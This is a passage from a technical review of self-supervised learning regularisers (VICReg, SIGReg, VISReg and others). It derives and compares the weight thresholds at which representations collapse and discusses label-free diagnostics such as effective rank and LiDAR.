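Consider a feature that has nearly collapsed, so that $s$ is tiny. The covariance penalty is proportional to $s^4$ and hardly matters any more. What remains is a contest between the hinge, which pushes $s$ up, and the invariance term, which pulls it down. In Dizayee's units, the slopes with respect to $s$ are

$$\text{pull} = 2(1-c)s, \qquad \text{push}_{\text{var}} = 2\mu s, \qquad \text{push}_{\text{std}} = \frac{\mu s}{\sqrt{s^2 + \epsilon}}$$

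For the variance hinge, both sides are proportional to $s$, so $s$ cancels. The feature grows if $\mu > 1 - c$ and otherwise collapses. The push does weaken as $s$ shrinks, but the pull weakens in proportion, which the argument in the 2021 paper leaves out.

The push from the standard-deviation hinge stays nearly constant as the feature shrinks, and weakens only once $s$ falls below $\sqrt{\epsilon} = 0.01$. The denominator is then about 0.01, so the push is about $100\mu s$. This is 50 times the push from the variance hinge, so the feature grows if $\mu > (1-c)/50$.

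The measured thresholds fit this derivation well. The variance hinge's threshold lies between 0.35 and 0.4, which implies a correlation between views of 0.60 to 0.65 near collapse. Dividing that threshold by 50 predicts 0.007 to 0.008 for the other hinge, and the measured value lies between 0.003 and 0.01. Dizayee also tried $\epsilon = 0.01$ with one seed. This changes the factor to $1/(2\sqrt{\epsilon}) = 5$ and the predicted threshold to 0.07 to 0.08. Training collapsed at 0.05 but not at 0.1. The paper doesn't report the correlation between views near collapse, and measuring it would be a good check.

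The same equations suggest why training starts late near the threshold. With $\mu = 0.01$ and $c = 0.625$, push and pull balance at $s = 0.009$, so the features stay tiny at first. If the encoder gradually learns features that agree better, $c$ rises, and at $c = 0.9$ the balance is at $s = 0.05$.

Dizayee also measured the ratio of the size of the hinge's gradient to that of the invariance term's gradient during training. With the variance hinge, this ratio hardly changed as a run collapsed, while with the standard-deviation hinge it rose as the features shrank, until the features reached the floor set by $\epsilon$. The ratio is misleading late in a successful run, when the hinge is zero for most features. At the end of one run with the variance hinge at $\mu = 1$, only 15% of features were still below the target.

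At the other end of the grid, accuracy dropped by two to three points at $\mu = 10$, and at $\mu = 100$ training diverged and the loss was no longer a valid number. Dizayee treats this as a separate failure and leaves it unexplained. Accuracy may have dropped because a strong hinge also inflates useless features. Under the standard-deviation hinge, a feature with a cross-view correlation of 0.25 settles at $s = 0.67$ when $\mu = 1$ but stays at full size when $\mu = 10$. Chen and He's warning applies to the chance-level accuracy at $\mu = 100$, which reflects numerical divergence and not collapse.

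These results show the effect of a variance term that is too weak or too strong for a fixed covariance weight. The study did not sweep the covariance weight itself, but a control at $\mu = 0.5$ raised it from 41 to 100. The score with the standard-deviation hinge rose from 89.2% to 89.5%, while the score with the variance hinge fell from 88.6% to 87.2%. This is consistent with a stronger penalty hurting first where the protection against shrinking is weaker, but two weights are limited evidence.

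### Comparing weights between implementations

A covariance weight of 100 sounds extreme next to VICReg's default of 1, but the two numbers multiply different things. Dizayee lists the differences.

| Term | Printed formula, 2021 | Official VICReg code | EB-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Sum over features | Average over features | Average over features |
| Variance | Sum of the two views | Average of the two views | Sum of the two views |
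| Covariance | Sum of squares, divided by $d$ | Sum of squares, divided by $d$ | Average over all $d(d-1)$ entries |

To convert from the official code to EB-JEPA's units, divide everything by the invariance weight:

$$\mu_{\text{EB}} = \frac{\mu}{2\lambda}, \qquad \nu_{\text{EB}} = \frac{\nu(d-1)}{\lambda}$$

For 1,024 features, VICReg's defaults become $\mu = 0.5$ and $\nu = 41$. Dizayee's 100 is therefore about 2.4 times the default covariance weight.

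With 8,192 features, the sum in the printed invariance term would multiply the invariance pull by 8,192. At the default weights and a cross-view correlation of 0.9, the pull on a nearly collapsed feature would then be 16 times the hinge's strongest push, and the network should collapse completely. Someone who implemented the printed formula with the published weights might well conclude that VICReg doesn't work.

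Averaging the variance term over the two views has a smaller effect. It halves the hinge, so in the one-feature model, shrinking would start at a covariance weight of 0.95 instead of 1.9. The default weight of 1 would then be just above this threshold, with $s = 0.98$.

VICReg's covariance term is a sum that grows with the number of features, so a weight tuned at one width is too strong or too weak at another. EB-JEPA uses an average, which doesn't grow with width. Under the same $1/(d-1)$ rule as for Barlow Twins, a VICReg weight of 1 at 8,192 features would correspond to 4 at 2,048. Mialon and colleagues instead scaled the weight inversely with the square root of the width, which gives 2. In the sweep by Garrido and colleagues at 2,048 features, ImageNet accuracy was 68.0% at a weight of 2 and 68.2% at 4, so either rule would have worked about equally well.

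At the original width of 8,192, VICReg's defaults convert to $\mu = 0.5$ and $\nu = 328$, and the collapsed run with all three weights at 1 converts to $\mu = 0.5$ and $\nu = 8{,}191$. That covariance weight is 82 times the one Dizayee used. But Dizayee warns against applying the thresholds to ImageNet, because the conversion matches the loss but not the dataset, the encoder or the batch size.

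## Replacing the covariance penalty with a test of the whole distribution

VICReg's variance and covariance terms check only the spread of each feature and the covariance of each pair, so features can satisfy both terms and still depend on one another. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) replaces the two terms with SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation). This single term compares the whole distribution of the embeddings with a standard Gaussian, in which every feature has mean 0 and variance 1 and all features are independent.

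### How SIGReg works

A batch holds far too few images to compare two distributions directly in hundreds of dimensions, so SIGReg compares their one-dimensional projections instead. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, two distributions are identical if their projections onto every direction match.

1. Draw random directions, each a vector $a$ of length 1. Balestriero and LeCun recommend starting with 1,024, and they draw new ones at every training step.
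2. Project the embeddings of one view onto each direction, which gives one number $u_b = a \cdot z_b$ per image.
3. Compute the characteristic function of these numbers, $\varphi(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_b e^{itu_b}$. Its real part is the average of $\cos(tu_b)$ and its imaginary part the average of $\sin(tu_b)$. Taken over all $t$, it determines the distribution completely.
4. Measure its distance from the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian, $e^{-t^2/2}$, using 17 values of $t$ between −5 and 5 to approximate the integral:

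$$T(a) = N\int \big|\varphi(t) - e^{-t^2/2}\big|^2\, e^{-t^2/2}\, dt$$

5. Average $T$ over all directions and views.

Statisticians know $T$ as the Epps–Pulley test. Its gradient stays bounded however extreme an embedding is, unlike the gradient of a test that compares high powers of the data. The full loss is

$$L = (1-\lambda) \times \text{invariance term} + \lambda \times \text{SIGReg}$$

where the invariance term is the squared distance from each view's embedding to the average embedding of the image's large crops. LeJEPA needs no predictor, stop-gradient or slowly updated copy of the network.

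### Two uncorrelated features that fail the test

Let feature $X$ be a standard Gaussian, and let feature $Y$ equal $X$ or $-X$, depending on a coin toss for each image. Both features have variance 1. Their covariance is zero because the products $X^2$ and $-X^2$ are equally likely, so VICReg's variance and covariance terms are both zero. But the two features always have the same absolute value, so every point $(X, Y)$ lies on one of two diagonal lines.

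Projecting the points onto the diagonal gives $(X+Y)/\sqrt{2}$, which is $\sqrt{2}X$ for half the images and exactly 0 for the rest. Its variance is still 1, but its characteristic function is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}e^{-t^2}$. At $t = 2$ that is 0.51, compared with 0.14 for a Gaussian. With 256 images, $T$ averages about 14 along this direction, compared with 1.1 for Gaussian data. SIGReg needs many directions because the projections onto the horizontal and vertical axes are exactly Gaussian.

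Balestriero and LeCun tried a harder version, with 100 points in 1,024 dimensions, where the X shape appeared in only two dimensions. Gradient descent on SIGReg unfolded the X with just 10 new directions per step.

They also show that testing only the average and standard deviation along each direction leads back to VICReg's target of uncorrelated features with variance 1. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) finds the same connection by expanding SIGReg near the Gaussian. One part of the expansion depends only on the covariance matrix $C$, and the rest involves higher-order statistics. The covariance part is proportional to the squared error in the variance along a direction, averaged over all directions. With $E = C - I$, this average works out to

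$$\frac{2\sum_{i,j} E_{ij}^2 + \big(\sum_i E_{ii}\big)^2}{d(d+2)}$$

So SIGReg still contains a covariance penalty, but the denominator makes it weak in wide embeddings.

### Why a Gaussian?

Balestriero and LeCun argue that the features should suit tasks that nobody has specified yet. For least-squares regression, they prove that the fitted coefficients have the lowest total variance when the features vary equally in all directions. For two features with variances 1 and 1, this total is proportional to $1/1 + 1/1 = 2$. With variances 1.8 and 0.2, it is $1/1.8 + 1/0.2 \approx 5.6$.

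The noisier coefficients don't make least-squares predictions worse, because least squares makes the same predictions after any invertible linear transformation of the features. Ridge regression does depend on scale, and the paper proves that unequal variances always increase its bias for some task. They also reduce it for others, such as a task that depends only on the direction with variance 1.8. For nearest-neighbour and kernel methods, the paper shows that a Gaussian minimises a measure of bias (for kernel methods, an upper bound on it) among smooth distributions with the same overall variance.

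The proofs also do not fully match the method, because they concern the features that a probe uses, whereas LeJEPA usually applies SIGReg after a projector. In its ImageNet-100 experiments, a ResNet-50 gained about four points when the projector had three layers instead of one.

### Varying the one remaining weight

SIGReg leaves a single weight to tune. Balestriero and LeCun trained a ResNet-50 for 400 epochs on ImageNet-100 with different values of this weight. The table gives some of their linear-probe results for different numbers of views per image.

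| SIGReg weight $\lambda$ | 2 views | 4 views | 8 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 81.41% | 79.88% | 76.67% |
| 0.01 | 83.49% | 84.36% | 83.59% |
| 0.02 | 82.99% | 84.68% | 83.49% |
| 0.05 | – | 83.00% | 84.32% |
| 0.1 | – | 82.91% | 83.66% |
| 0.2 | – | 78.58% | 82.16% |
| 0.5 | – | – | 77.72% |

Accuracy falls gradually when the SIGReg weight $\lambda$ is high. With eight views, raising $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 0.5 makes SIGReg 19 times stronger relative to the invariance term and lowers accuracy by 6.6 points. Accuracy is more sensitive to a high $\lambda$ with four views. The paper recommends 0.05 and describes performance as stable, which is fair for eight views if $\lambda$ stays within a factor of about two of that value. It also reports that ranking runs by training loss divided by $\lambda^{0.4}$ gave almost the same order as ranking them by linear probe accuracy, so a user could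 choose $\lambda$ without labels.

*A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* compared SIGReg and VICReg on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 trained for 300 epochs. (Balestriero and LeCun are among its authors.) These are the three best settings and the worst setting for each method.

| SIGReg weight | Accuracy | VICReg variance weight | VICReg covariance weight | Accuracy |
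|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.88% | 1 | 100 | 90.12% |
| 1 | 86.94% | 1 | 10 | 89.93% |
| 100 | 80.86% | 10 | 10 | 89.20% |
| 0.1 | 27.20% | 100 | 100 | 10.00% |

SIGReg lost ten points when its weight was ten times too large. EB-JEPA's best weight of 10 and LeJEPA's recommended 0.05 are probably on different scales. LeJEPA multiplies the statistic by the batch size, so for 256 images its 0.05 is equivalent to a weight of $0.05 \times 256 / 0.95 \approx 13$ without that factor. If EB-JEPA leaves the factor out, the two recommended weights are close.

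The EB-JEPA paper concludes that VICReg can match SIGReg's peak but needs more careful tuning. It gives average accuracies of 89.22% for SIGReg and 84.90% for VICReg. The weight sweep alone is weak support for this conclusion. The four SIGReg scores in the table average 71.5%, so the 89.22% must come from a different set of runs. A tenfold change in VICReg's covariance weight lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, less than a tenfold change in SIGReg's weight did in either direction.

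The best run and the VICReg run that scored at chance both used a covariance weight of 100 and differed only in the variance weight, so the chance-level score isn't evidence against a strong covariance penalty either. Dizayee found that training diverges numerically at a variance weight of 100. The practical case for SIGReg is that it has one weight to tune, which is simpler than tuning two.

### Too much SIGReg on sound and video

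A stronger SIGReg weight can still eliminate invariance, because Gaussian noise that is unrelated between views satisfies SIGReg perfectly. In *LeAVJEPA*, Robson, Mentu and colleagues (2026) measured this in one network trained on video clips with sound. Some views contained both sound and pictures, and others contained only one of them.

| SIGReg weight | Spread of the features | Agreement between views | Linear probe |
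|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Falls to about 0.0001 | Perfect | Near chance |
| 0.03 or 0.05 | Close to 1 | Good | About 65–70% |
| 0.10 | Close to 1 | Poor | About 13% |
| 1 | About 1 | None learned | Near chance |

The probe scores for weights from 0.03 to 0.10 come from training clips at epoch 21. With no SIGReg, the network collapsed completely. With SIGReg alone, the features had a healthy spread but the views never aligned. The Barlow Twins run that scored 0.1% with only its redundancy penalty lacks this measurement of feature spread and view alignment.

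The run at 0.10 is even more informative because it kept the invariance term. Its invariance loss levelled off at 0.33 instead of falling towards 0.1. If the code averages over features, as LeJEPA's does, completely unrelated views would give a loss of about 1, so agreement between views was partly lost. Robson and colleagues likewise describe the result as a loss of view alignment rather than collapse.

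Doubling the weight from 0.05 to 0.10 severely worsened the results here, but on ImageNet-100 with eight views it lowered the score by only 0.7 points. Matching a sound to a picture is harder than matching two crops of one photograph, which may leave the invariance term less able to counterbalance the distribution test. The batches were also small, at 32 clips. Each setting had a single run, and longer training might have narrowed the gap.

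### Adding a length penalty to VICReg

*Radial-VCReg* keeps all of VICReg's terms and adds a penalty on the length of each embedding. In a standard Gaussian with $d$ features, lengths follow a chi distribution and cluster near $\sqrt{d}$, about 22.6 for 512 features. One part of the new penalty pulls every length towards $\sqrt{d-1}$, and the other keeps the lengths from all becoming equal. Each part has its own weight, so Radial-VCReg has more weights to tune than VICReg.

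The extra penalty detects the X shape, which has too many points near its centre. In the paper's experiment, gradient descent on VICReg's variance and covariance terms left such points where they were, while the radial version spread them into a round cloud. Correct lengths don't guarantee a Gaussian, though. Suppose each point lies on the horizontal or vertical axis, with all four directions equally likely, and its length follows a chi distribution with two degrees of freedom. The features then have variance 1, zero covariance and correct lengths, but the points form a cross.

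| Dataset and encoder | Embedding features | VICReg | With the length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 512 | 64.23% | 65.99% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 2,048 | 67.99% | 68.25% |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 512 | 60.30% | 61.33% |
| ImageNet-10 | 512 | 93.20% | 94.73% |
| ImageNet-10 | 2,048 | 93.53% | 93.93% |
| ImageNet-10 | 8,192 | 93.33% | 93.33% |

The gain is one to two points with narrow embeddings and disappears with wide ones. On CIFAR-100, widening plain VICReg to 2,048 features helped more than adding the penalty at 512 features.

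### VISReg: separate terms for scale and shape

Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026), in *VISReg*, kept VICReg's division into separate terms but replaced the covariance term.

- The scale term is the average of $(1-s_j)^2$, where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of feature $j$. Unlike VICReg's hinge, it also penalises a spread above 1.
- The shape term standardises the features, projects them onto random directions, sorts the projected values and compares them with the values expected from a Gaussian. A stop-gradient on the standard deviations keeps this term from changing the scale.
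- A third term pulls the average embedding towards zero.

Shrinking the features lowers VICReg's covariance penalty but not VISReg's shape term. VISReg also has an advantage over SIGReg. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, its gradient stayed strong as the embeddings collapsed, while SIGReg's faded.

For features with a tiny standard deviation $s$, the integral in $T$ is only about $1.6s^2$ below its value at complete collapse. SIGReg's push against collapse therefore weakens in proportion to $s$, as the variance hinge's did in Dizayee's experiment, so SIGReg should also have a threshold weight. If EB-JEPA omits the batch-size factor and the correlation between views near collapse is about 0.6, as Dizayee's thresholds implied, features should recover only above a SIGReg weight of roughly 0.2 to 0.5. This would explain why EB-JEPA's accuracy was 27.20% at a weight of 0.1 and 86.94% at 1.

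Wu and colleagues compared the methods on two difficult datasets. ImageNet-LT has many images of some classes and very few of others, and Galaxy10 consists of pictures of galaxies in which most of the frame is black.

| Method | ImageNet-LT | Galaxy10 |
|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 33.08% | 79.93% |
| SIGReg | 32.00% | 80.50% |
| VISReg, equal weights | 32.11% | 80.51% |
| VISReg, larger shape weight | 35.14% | 80.76% |

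VISReg beat VICReg by 2.1 points on ImageNet-LT and 0.8 on Galaxy10, but only with the larger shape weight. At equal weights, it was a point worse than VICReg on ImageNet-LT. On the full ImageNet, VISReg and LeJEPA both reached 75.6% after 100 epochs with the same large vision transformer, and VISReg averaged slightly higher when probed on other datasets (80.7% against 79.5%).

Changing the overall weight of VISReg's regulariser had little effect on ImageNet accuracy in the range that Wu and colleagues tested. Accuracy was 67.98% at a weight of 0.7, 69.19% at 0.9 and 69.04% at 0.95. The range starts high because VISReg's loss, unlike SIGReg's, has no batch-size factor.

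VISReg also works with fewer random directions. With 512 features on one GPU, when the number of directions was cut from 1,024 to 128, SIGReg lost 13.9 points and VISReg lost 2.4. Both methods avoid the covariance matrix, which takes compute that grows with the square of the number of features. But Wu and colleagues found that the best accuracy requires more directions than features, so on a single GPU the compute again grows quadratically. They solve this by having each of several GPUs draw its own directions.

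### Regularising a stored table

All these penalties estimate a distribution from one batch, which is unreliable when memory limits the batch to a few images, as with three-dimensional medical scans. Almpanakis and Kreshuk (2026), in *IConE*, moved the penalty to a stored table with one trainable vector per training image. The loss adds three terms with equal weights:

- Different views of an image should have similar features.
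- Each view should be similar to its image's vector in the table.
- Vectors of different images should not point in similar directions. The penalty is the square of their cosine similarity if it is positive, and zero otherwise.

Only the table receives the gradient that pushes images apart, so training works even with one image per batch. The table takes 7.7 megabytes for 5,000 images with 384 features each. Almpanakis and Kreshuk report better linear-probe accuracy than existing methods on medical images with batch sizes of 1 to 64.

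They consider three regularisers for the table: their pairwise penalty, VICReg's variance and covariance terms, and SIGReg. The pairwise penalty compares 12.5 million pairs for 5,000 images, and would have to compare about 820 billion pairs for ImageNet's 1.28 million images. The computation for the other two grows in proportion to the number of images, so they are the natural choice for large datasets.

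In VICReg or LeJEPA, the encoder can lower the penalty by adding noise that differs between views. Such noise can't make IConE's table more diverse, because all views of an image share one vector in it. The encoder could still memorise an arbitrary vector for each training image, which would satisfy all three terms without producing useful features for new images.

### Is the Gaussian target right?

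The best target distribution has differed between experiments. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) compared SIGReg with VICReg-style whitening and several other target distributions, and the full Gaussian version performed best overall. *Lorentz symmetry in self-supervised representation learning* (2026) tried SIGReg with Gaussian, spherical and Laplace targets, and the Laplace target, which has heavier tails than the Gaussian, gave the highest probe accuracy with both architectures.

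Das and Chaudhari (2026) make the most direct criticism in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*. They first show that SIGReg is a weak test of its target distribution. They generated batches of 256 embeddings with 64 features, restricted them to 48 dimensions, and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. Every batch passed as Gaussian at the 5% level, and 90% still passed when restricted to 32 dimensions.

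The covariance formula above explains much of this. If the variance is spread evenly over 48 of 64 dimensions and is zero in the rest, the average squared error in the variance along a direction is 0.010. With a batch of 256, sampling alone produces an error of about $2/256 = 0.008$, so the two are hard to tell apart. Testing more directions doesn't help, but a batch of 1,024 reduces the sampling error to 0.002, and the test then rejects the 48-dimensional batches.

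A network can't adjust every batch separately in this way, and low-rank embeddings still have a higher average SIGReg loss over many batches, so the gradient should favour full rank. However, Das and Chaudhari also found that the embeddings' effective dimension stayed far below the number of features throughout real LeJEPA training.

They also object that the Gaussian target conflicts with the invariance term. In a standard Gaussian, an embedding's length is independent of its direction. But if all views of an image have the same length $\rho$, the image's share of the invariance loss is proportional to $\rho^2 D$, where $D$ measures how much the views disagree in direction. For example, if two images have $D$ of 0.1 and 0.4 and the available lengths are 7 and 9, giving the longer embedding to the first image makes the sum of $\rho^2 D$ equal to $81 \times 0.1 + 49 \times 0.4 = 27.7$, while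 the reverse makes it 37.3. The invariance term is therefore lower when images whose views disagree more have shorter embeddings, and trained LeJEPA encoders show this pattern.

Das and Chaudhari tested the two objections separately by training a vision transformer on ImageNet-100 for 100 epochs.

| Regulariser | Linear probe |
|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.92% |
| Gaussian lengths, uniform directions, lengths independent of directions | 79.98% |
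| The same without the independence requirement | 81.00% |
| PolarReg | 82.42% |

Enforcing the Gaussian more strictly improved results, and dropping part of the Gaussian requirement then improved them further. PolarReg, the final method, computes a target position for each embedding and moves the embedding towards it, using the same two step sizes in every experiment. On ImageNet, a mid-sized vision transformer trained with PolarReg for 400 epochs reached 76.7%, compared with 75.7% for VISReg. DINO, which has no explicit penalty on the distribution, reached 78.2% with the same architecture and number of epochs.

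## Representations that pass the collapse tests and still perform poorly

High variance, low correlation and high effective rank each rule out a particular failure. All three can be measured without labels, so it would be convenient if together they also showed that a representation is good. Garrido and colleagues used 110 networks to test whether effective rank indicates a good representation.

### How well rank predicts accuracy

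Their method, RankMe, chooses between runs that differ in one setting, such as a loss weight or the learning rate.

1. Pass 25,600 training images through the encoder and projector of each run.
2. Compute the effective rank of the embeddings.
3. Pick the run with the highest rank. If several runs tie, pick the first setting that reached that rank.

The argument for this starts from regression. A linear probe cannot raise the rank of its input, so if the targets span more dimensions than the embeddings do, some error always remains. Accurate classification can require fewer dimensions. A thousand classes spaced evenly around a circle use only two dimensions, and a linear classifier can still separate them all because each class scores highest along its own direction. The argument also concerns embeddings, while later tasks use representations. To connect the two, Garrido and colleagues relied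 on measurements, which showed that accuracy on embeddings and accuracy on representations rose nearly together.

They compared choosing by rank with choosing by labelled ImageNet accuracy. These are linear-probe results on the representation for five of their nine searches. (The temperature is a number that scales similarities in the loss.)

| Setting searched | ImageNet, chosen by labels | ImageNet, chosen by rank | 11 datasets, chosen by labels | 11 datasets, chosen by rank |
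|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg covariance weight | 68.2% | 67.8% | 68.7% | 67.7% |
| VICReg invariance weight | 68.2% | 67.9% | 68.7% | 68.3% |
| VICReg learning rate | 68.6% | 68.2% | 68.9% | 68.7% |
| SimCLR temperature | 68.5% | 67.1% | 68.7% | 67.5% |
| DINO student temperature | 72.4% | 72.4% | 72.5% | 72.5% |

Over all nine searches, choosing by rank lowered ImageNet accuracy by an average of 0.4 points, a small loss for a method that uses no labels.

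Garrido and colleagues call high rank necessary but not sufficient, and some of their full-rank runs were degenerate. "Necessary" is a bit strong, since the VICReg run with an effective rank of 102 lost only about four points on ImageNet.

The redundancy weight is one of the harder hyperparameters to choose with RankMe. For the seven VICReg covariance weights tabulated earlier, the Spearman correlation between rank and accuracy (1 if the two orderings match, −1 if one reverses the other) is 0.68 on ImageNet and −0.36 on Stanford Cars. Choosing the weight with the highest rank gives 16, which has the lowest accuracy of the seven on Stanford Cars.

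### Why noise has a high rank

White noise satisfies VICReg's variance and covariance terms. It also spreads equally in all directions, so its effective rank is as high as possible. *LiDAR* (Thilak, Huang et al., 2023) proposes a measure meant to ignore such noise.

It uses several views of each image. Let $\Sigma_b$ be the covariance of the images' average embeddings, and $\Sigma_w$ the covariance of individual views around their own image's average. LiDAR is the effective rank, computed from eigenvalues, of

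$$\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2}$$

Noise that is unrelated between views averages out over many views of an image, so it adds to $\Sigma_w$ but not to $\Sigma_b$. The table shows the effect for ten uncorrelated features with variance 1 and a cross-view correlation of 0.9, ignoring sampling error.

| Embedding | Effective rank | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| The ten features alone | 10 | 10 |
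| Ten noise features added, same standard deviation | 20 | 10 |
| Ten noise features added, a tenth of the standard deviation | 13.6 | 10 |
| The ten features alone, with cross-view correlation down to 0.1 | 10 | 10 |

The third row shows how sensitive effective rank is to weak noise with only 1% of the variance of the useful features. In the last row, all ten features lose agreement equally and every eigenvalue falls from 9 to 0.11, but LiDAR stays at 10 because an effective rank does not depend on scale. LiDAR therefore detects noise in some features better than a loss of invariance in all of them.

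Thilak and colleagues trained VICReg with 32 combinations of settings and compared each measure with linear-probe accuracy. After 100 epochs, the Spearman correlation was 0.32 for effective rank and 0.92 for LiDAR. Computing effective rank on randomly altered images, as in training, raised its correlation to 0.52. They measured the rank of representations, whereas RankMe was designed for embeddings, so this isn't quite a test of RankMe. LiDAR's correlation with accuracy was much lower on VICReg's embeddings, and in some cases negative.

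LiDAR's advantage over effective rank was also smaller on I-JEPA, which hides parts of an image and predicts their features. Across 20 random combinations of settings, the correlations were 0.947 for effective rank and 0.951 for LiDAR. Although both measures ordered most runs correctly, the checkpoint with the highest effective rank scored only 53.4%, while the best available scored 69.0%. Selecting by LiDAR gave a checkpoint that scored 61.2% or 66.9%, depending on which of I-JEPA's two encoders supplied the features.

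### Brain recordings: variance across the wrong thing

In *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?*, Guetschel, El Ouahidi and colleagues (2026) found features that varied a great deal but held little information about the recording. EEG measures electrical activity at many points on the scalp, called channels. The team cut 30-second recordings into one-second patches per channel, hid about 55% of the patches, and trained a network to predict the features that a slowly updated copy of its encoder computed for the hidden ones. The loss had no variance or redundancy term.

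In this comparison, only the shape of the hidden regions varied. Scores were scaled on each dataset so that the worst of the 58 networks got 0 and the best got 1. The best mask, which hid two-second blocks of neighbouring channels, gave an average score of 0.83 over 12 datasets. A mask that hid every channel for two seconds at a time gave 0.05.

To see what had happened, they split each feature vector into two parts:

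$$z(n, c, t) = \mu(c, t) + \delta(n, c, t)$$

Here $n$ is the recording, $c$ the channel and $t$ the time within the recording. The first part is the average over recordings, so it depends only on position, meaning channel and time. The second part depends on content. During training under the failing mask, the position part grew two- to threefold and the content part shrank by a factor of 5 to 10. The encoder had learned something close to a fixed table of vectors, one per position. Such a table makes the prediction task easy because the predictor is given the position of each hidden patch. A network trained to reconstruct the raw signal did not fail this way under the same mask, because a fixed table can't reproduce a signal that differs between recordings.

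A variance check that pools patches from all positions can miss complete collapse at each position. Suppose a feature is 1 at channel A and −1 at channel B in every recording. Its variance over all patches is 1, but its variance over recordings is zero at either channel.

Guetschel and colleagues had set automatic alarms for a standard deviation below 0.01, an exploding loss and a loss that vanished early. None went off. The effective rank of the position table even rose, from about 5 to about 25. They argue that VICReg's variance and covariance terms would not have helped, since the table already satisfies both, but they did not test this. Whether the terms help should depend on how one computes them, because a variance term applied across recordings at each position separately would penalise the table.

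The ratio of variation between recordings to variation between channels did reveal the failure. For the failing mask, it was 0.024 on one of the two datasets examined and 0.047 on the other, compared with 0.36 to 0.56 for the other masks with two-second blocks. Across ten networks, the logarithm of this ratio had a correlation of 0.95 with the final score on one dataset and 0.91 on the other. Six of those networks used masks that hid every channel at once, and five of the six predicted features rather than the raw signal. The difference between these five networks and the other five could therefore account for much of the correlation. The ratio also requires every recording to have the same channels, which was not the case in the mixed training data.

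Linear probes could still predict the strength of fast brain rhythms from the failed features, but mostly could not predict the strength of slow ones.

### MetaMask: do some features do harm?

Features can also vary with the image, agree between views and still record something irrelevant, such as the background. *MetaMask* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2022) argues that decorrelation encourages this. An image contains a limited amount of useful information, so features that aren't allowed to repeat one another eventually have to record something else.

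In their main experiment, Li and colleagues kept a trained Barlow Twins encoder fixed, set randomly chosen features of its output to zero, and measured accuracy. They repeated this with many random selections and varied the share of features removed. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier on CIFAR-10 and a linear probe on ImageNet. On both datasets, some masked representations gave higher accuracy than the complete one. The masks that improved accuracy removed a smaller share of the features on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of features per class, which is about two on ImageNet and 51 on CIFAR-10.

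This evidence is weaker than it seems, because some of the many masks would beat the baseline by chance even if masking a few features had no effect. Choosing the best masks on one set of images and testing them on another would show whether the gains are due to chance. A linear probe, unlike a nearest-neighbour classifier, can give a harmful feature zero weight, so a gain from masking on ImageNet would mean that the probe had overfitted or had not finished training.

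Li and colleagues also widened the projector's output and saw accuracy rise and then fall on both datasets. Zbontar and colleagues had found only gains from extra width. Irrelevant features could explain the fall, but so could a fixed redundancy weight, which penalises redundancy more heavily in a wider embedding.

The proposed remedy gives every feature of the representation a trainable weight. Training alternates between two steps. The first updates the encoder and projectors on a Barlow Twins loss plus a contrastive loss. The second makes a trial update of the encoder and adjusts the feature weights to lower the contrastive loss after that update. The method uses no labels, so it treats a feature as harmful if it makes images harder to tell apart, which isn't always the same as being harmful to a later task.

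### Lattice physics: leaving the covariance term out

*Weight-Space Physics* (Göbel, Ebelt et al., 2026) describes a rare case in which the number of dimensions a representation should have is known. It studies a simulated physical field on a small grid, whose behaviour depends on two numbers, the couplings. For each of 361 pairs of couplings, a separate network generated samples of the field. The researchers then trained another model with a VICReg-style loss, using the couplings and the 19,689 weights of the matching network as the two views. The embedding had 16 features, although only the two couplings varied.

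One study dropped the covariance term so that the embedding could settle into fewer dimensions, and compared this with the usual covariance weight of 1. A decoder turned embeddings back into network weights, so it could generate a sampling network for couplings outside the training set. Sampling quality is 1 for a perfect sampler.

| Measurement | Without covariance term | With covariance term |
|---|---|---|
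| Directions holding 95% of the variance | 2.0 | 13.2 |
| Dimension estimated from distances between neighbours | 2.01 | 2.36 |
| Sampling quality, inside the training range | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Sampling quality, one coupling outside the range | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Sampling quality, both couplings outside the range | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Simpler data, inside the range | 0.976 | 0.973 |
| Simpler data, both couplings outside the range | 0.51 | 0.32 |

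The sampling networks all descended from one parent network in the simpler data but from two in the main data, so the main data's weights jump halfway across the range. The covariance term made almost no difference inside the range of the simpler data, so the harm appeared only when the model had to bridge the jump or extrapolate.

The better model is dimensionally collapsed by the definition used so far, since it has 16 features in two dimensions. Anyone choosing between the models by effective rank would have picked the worse one.

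The first two rows of the table suggest how the penalty used the extra directions. It could not add physical information, but it could bend the two-dimensional sheet of embeddings through more of the space. The same thing happens with a single angle $\theta$. If it is spread evenly around the circle, the features $\cos\theta$, $\sin\theta$, $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$ have equal variance and zero correlation. Their effective rank is 4, yet one number determines all of them. A curved sheet is presumably harder to extend beyond the data, which would explain the poor extrapolation. (The estimate of 2.36 uses only the five leading directions, so it may miss some of the structure.)

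A projector's nonlinearity can inflate rank on photographs too. When Garrido and colleagues trained VICReg on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal pictures, the embeddings reached effective ranks above 2,048, even though the projector computed these embeddings from only 2,048 features. They capped such values at 2,048.

The lattice study covers one physical theory and two covariance weights, so a small non-zero weight might have worked as well as none. On photographs, which vary in far more than two ways, adding the covariance term to VICReg raised accuracy by 11 points.

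### What to log during training

Four measurements separate most of the failures described so far.

- **Feature standard deviation.** Measure it on the embedding before any standardisation. If one input yields many feature vectors, as in EEG, also measure it across inputs at a fixed position.
- **Effective rank before and after the projector.** Use many more images than features. A batch of 256 images can't show a rank above 255 once the average is subtracted, while 10,000 images gave at least 95% of the final value for Garrido and colleagues' 2,048 features.
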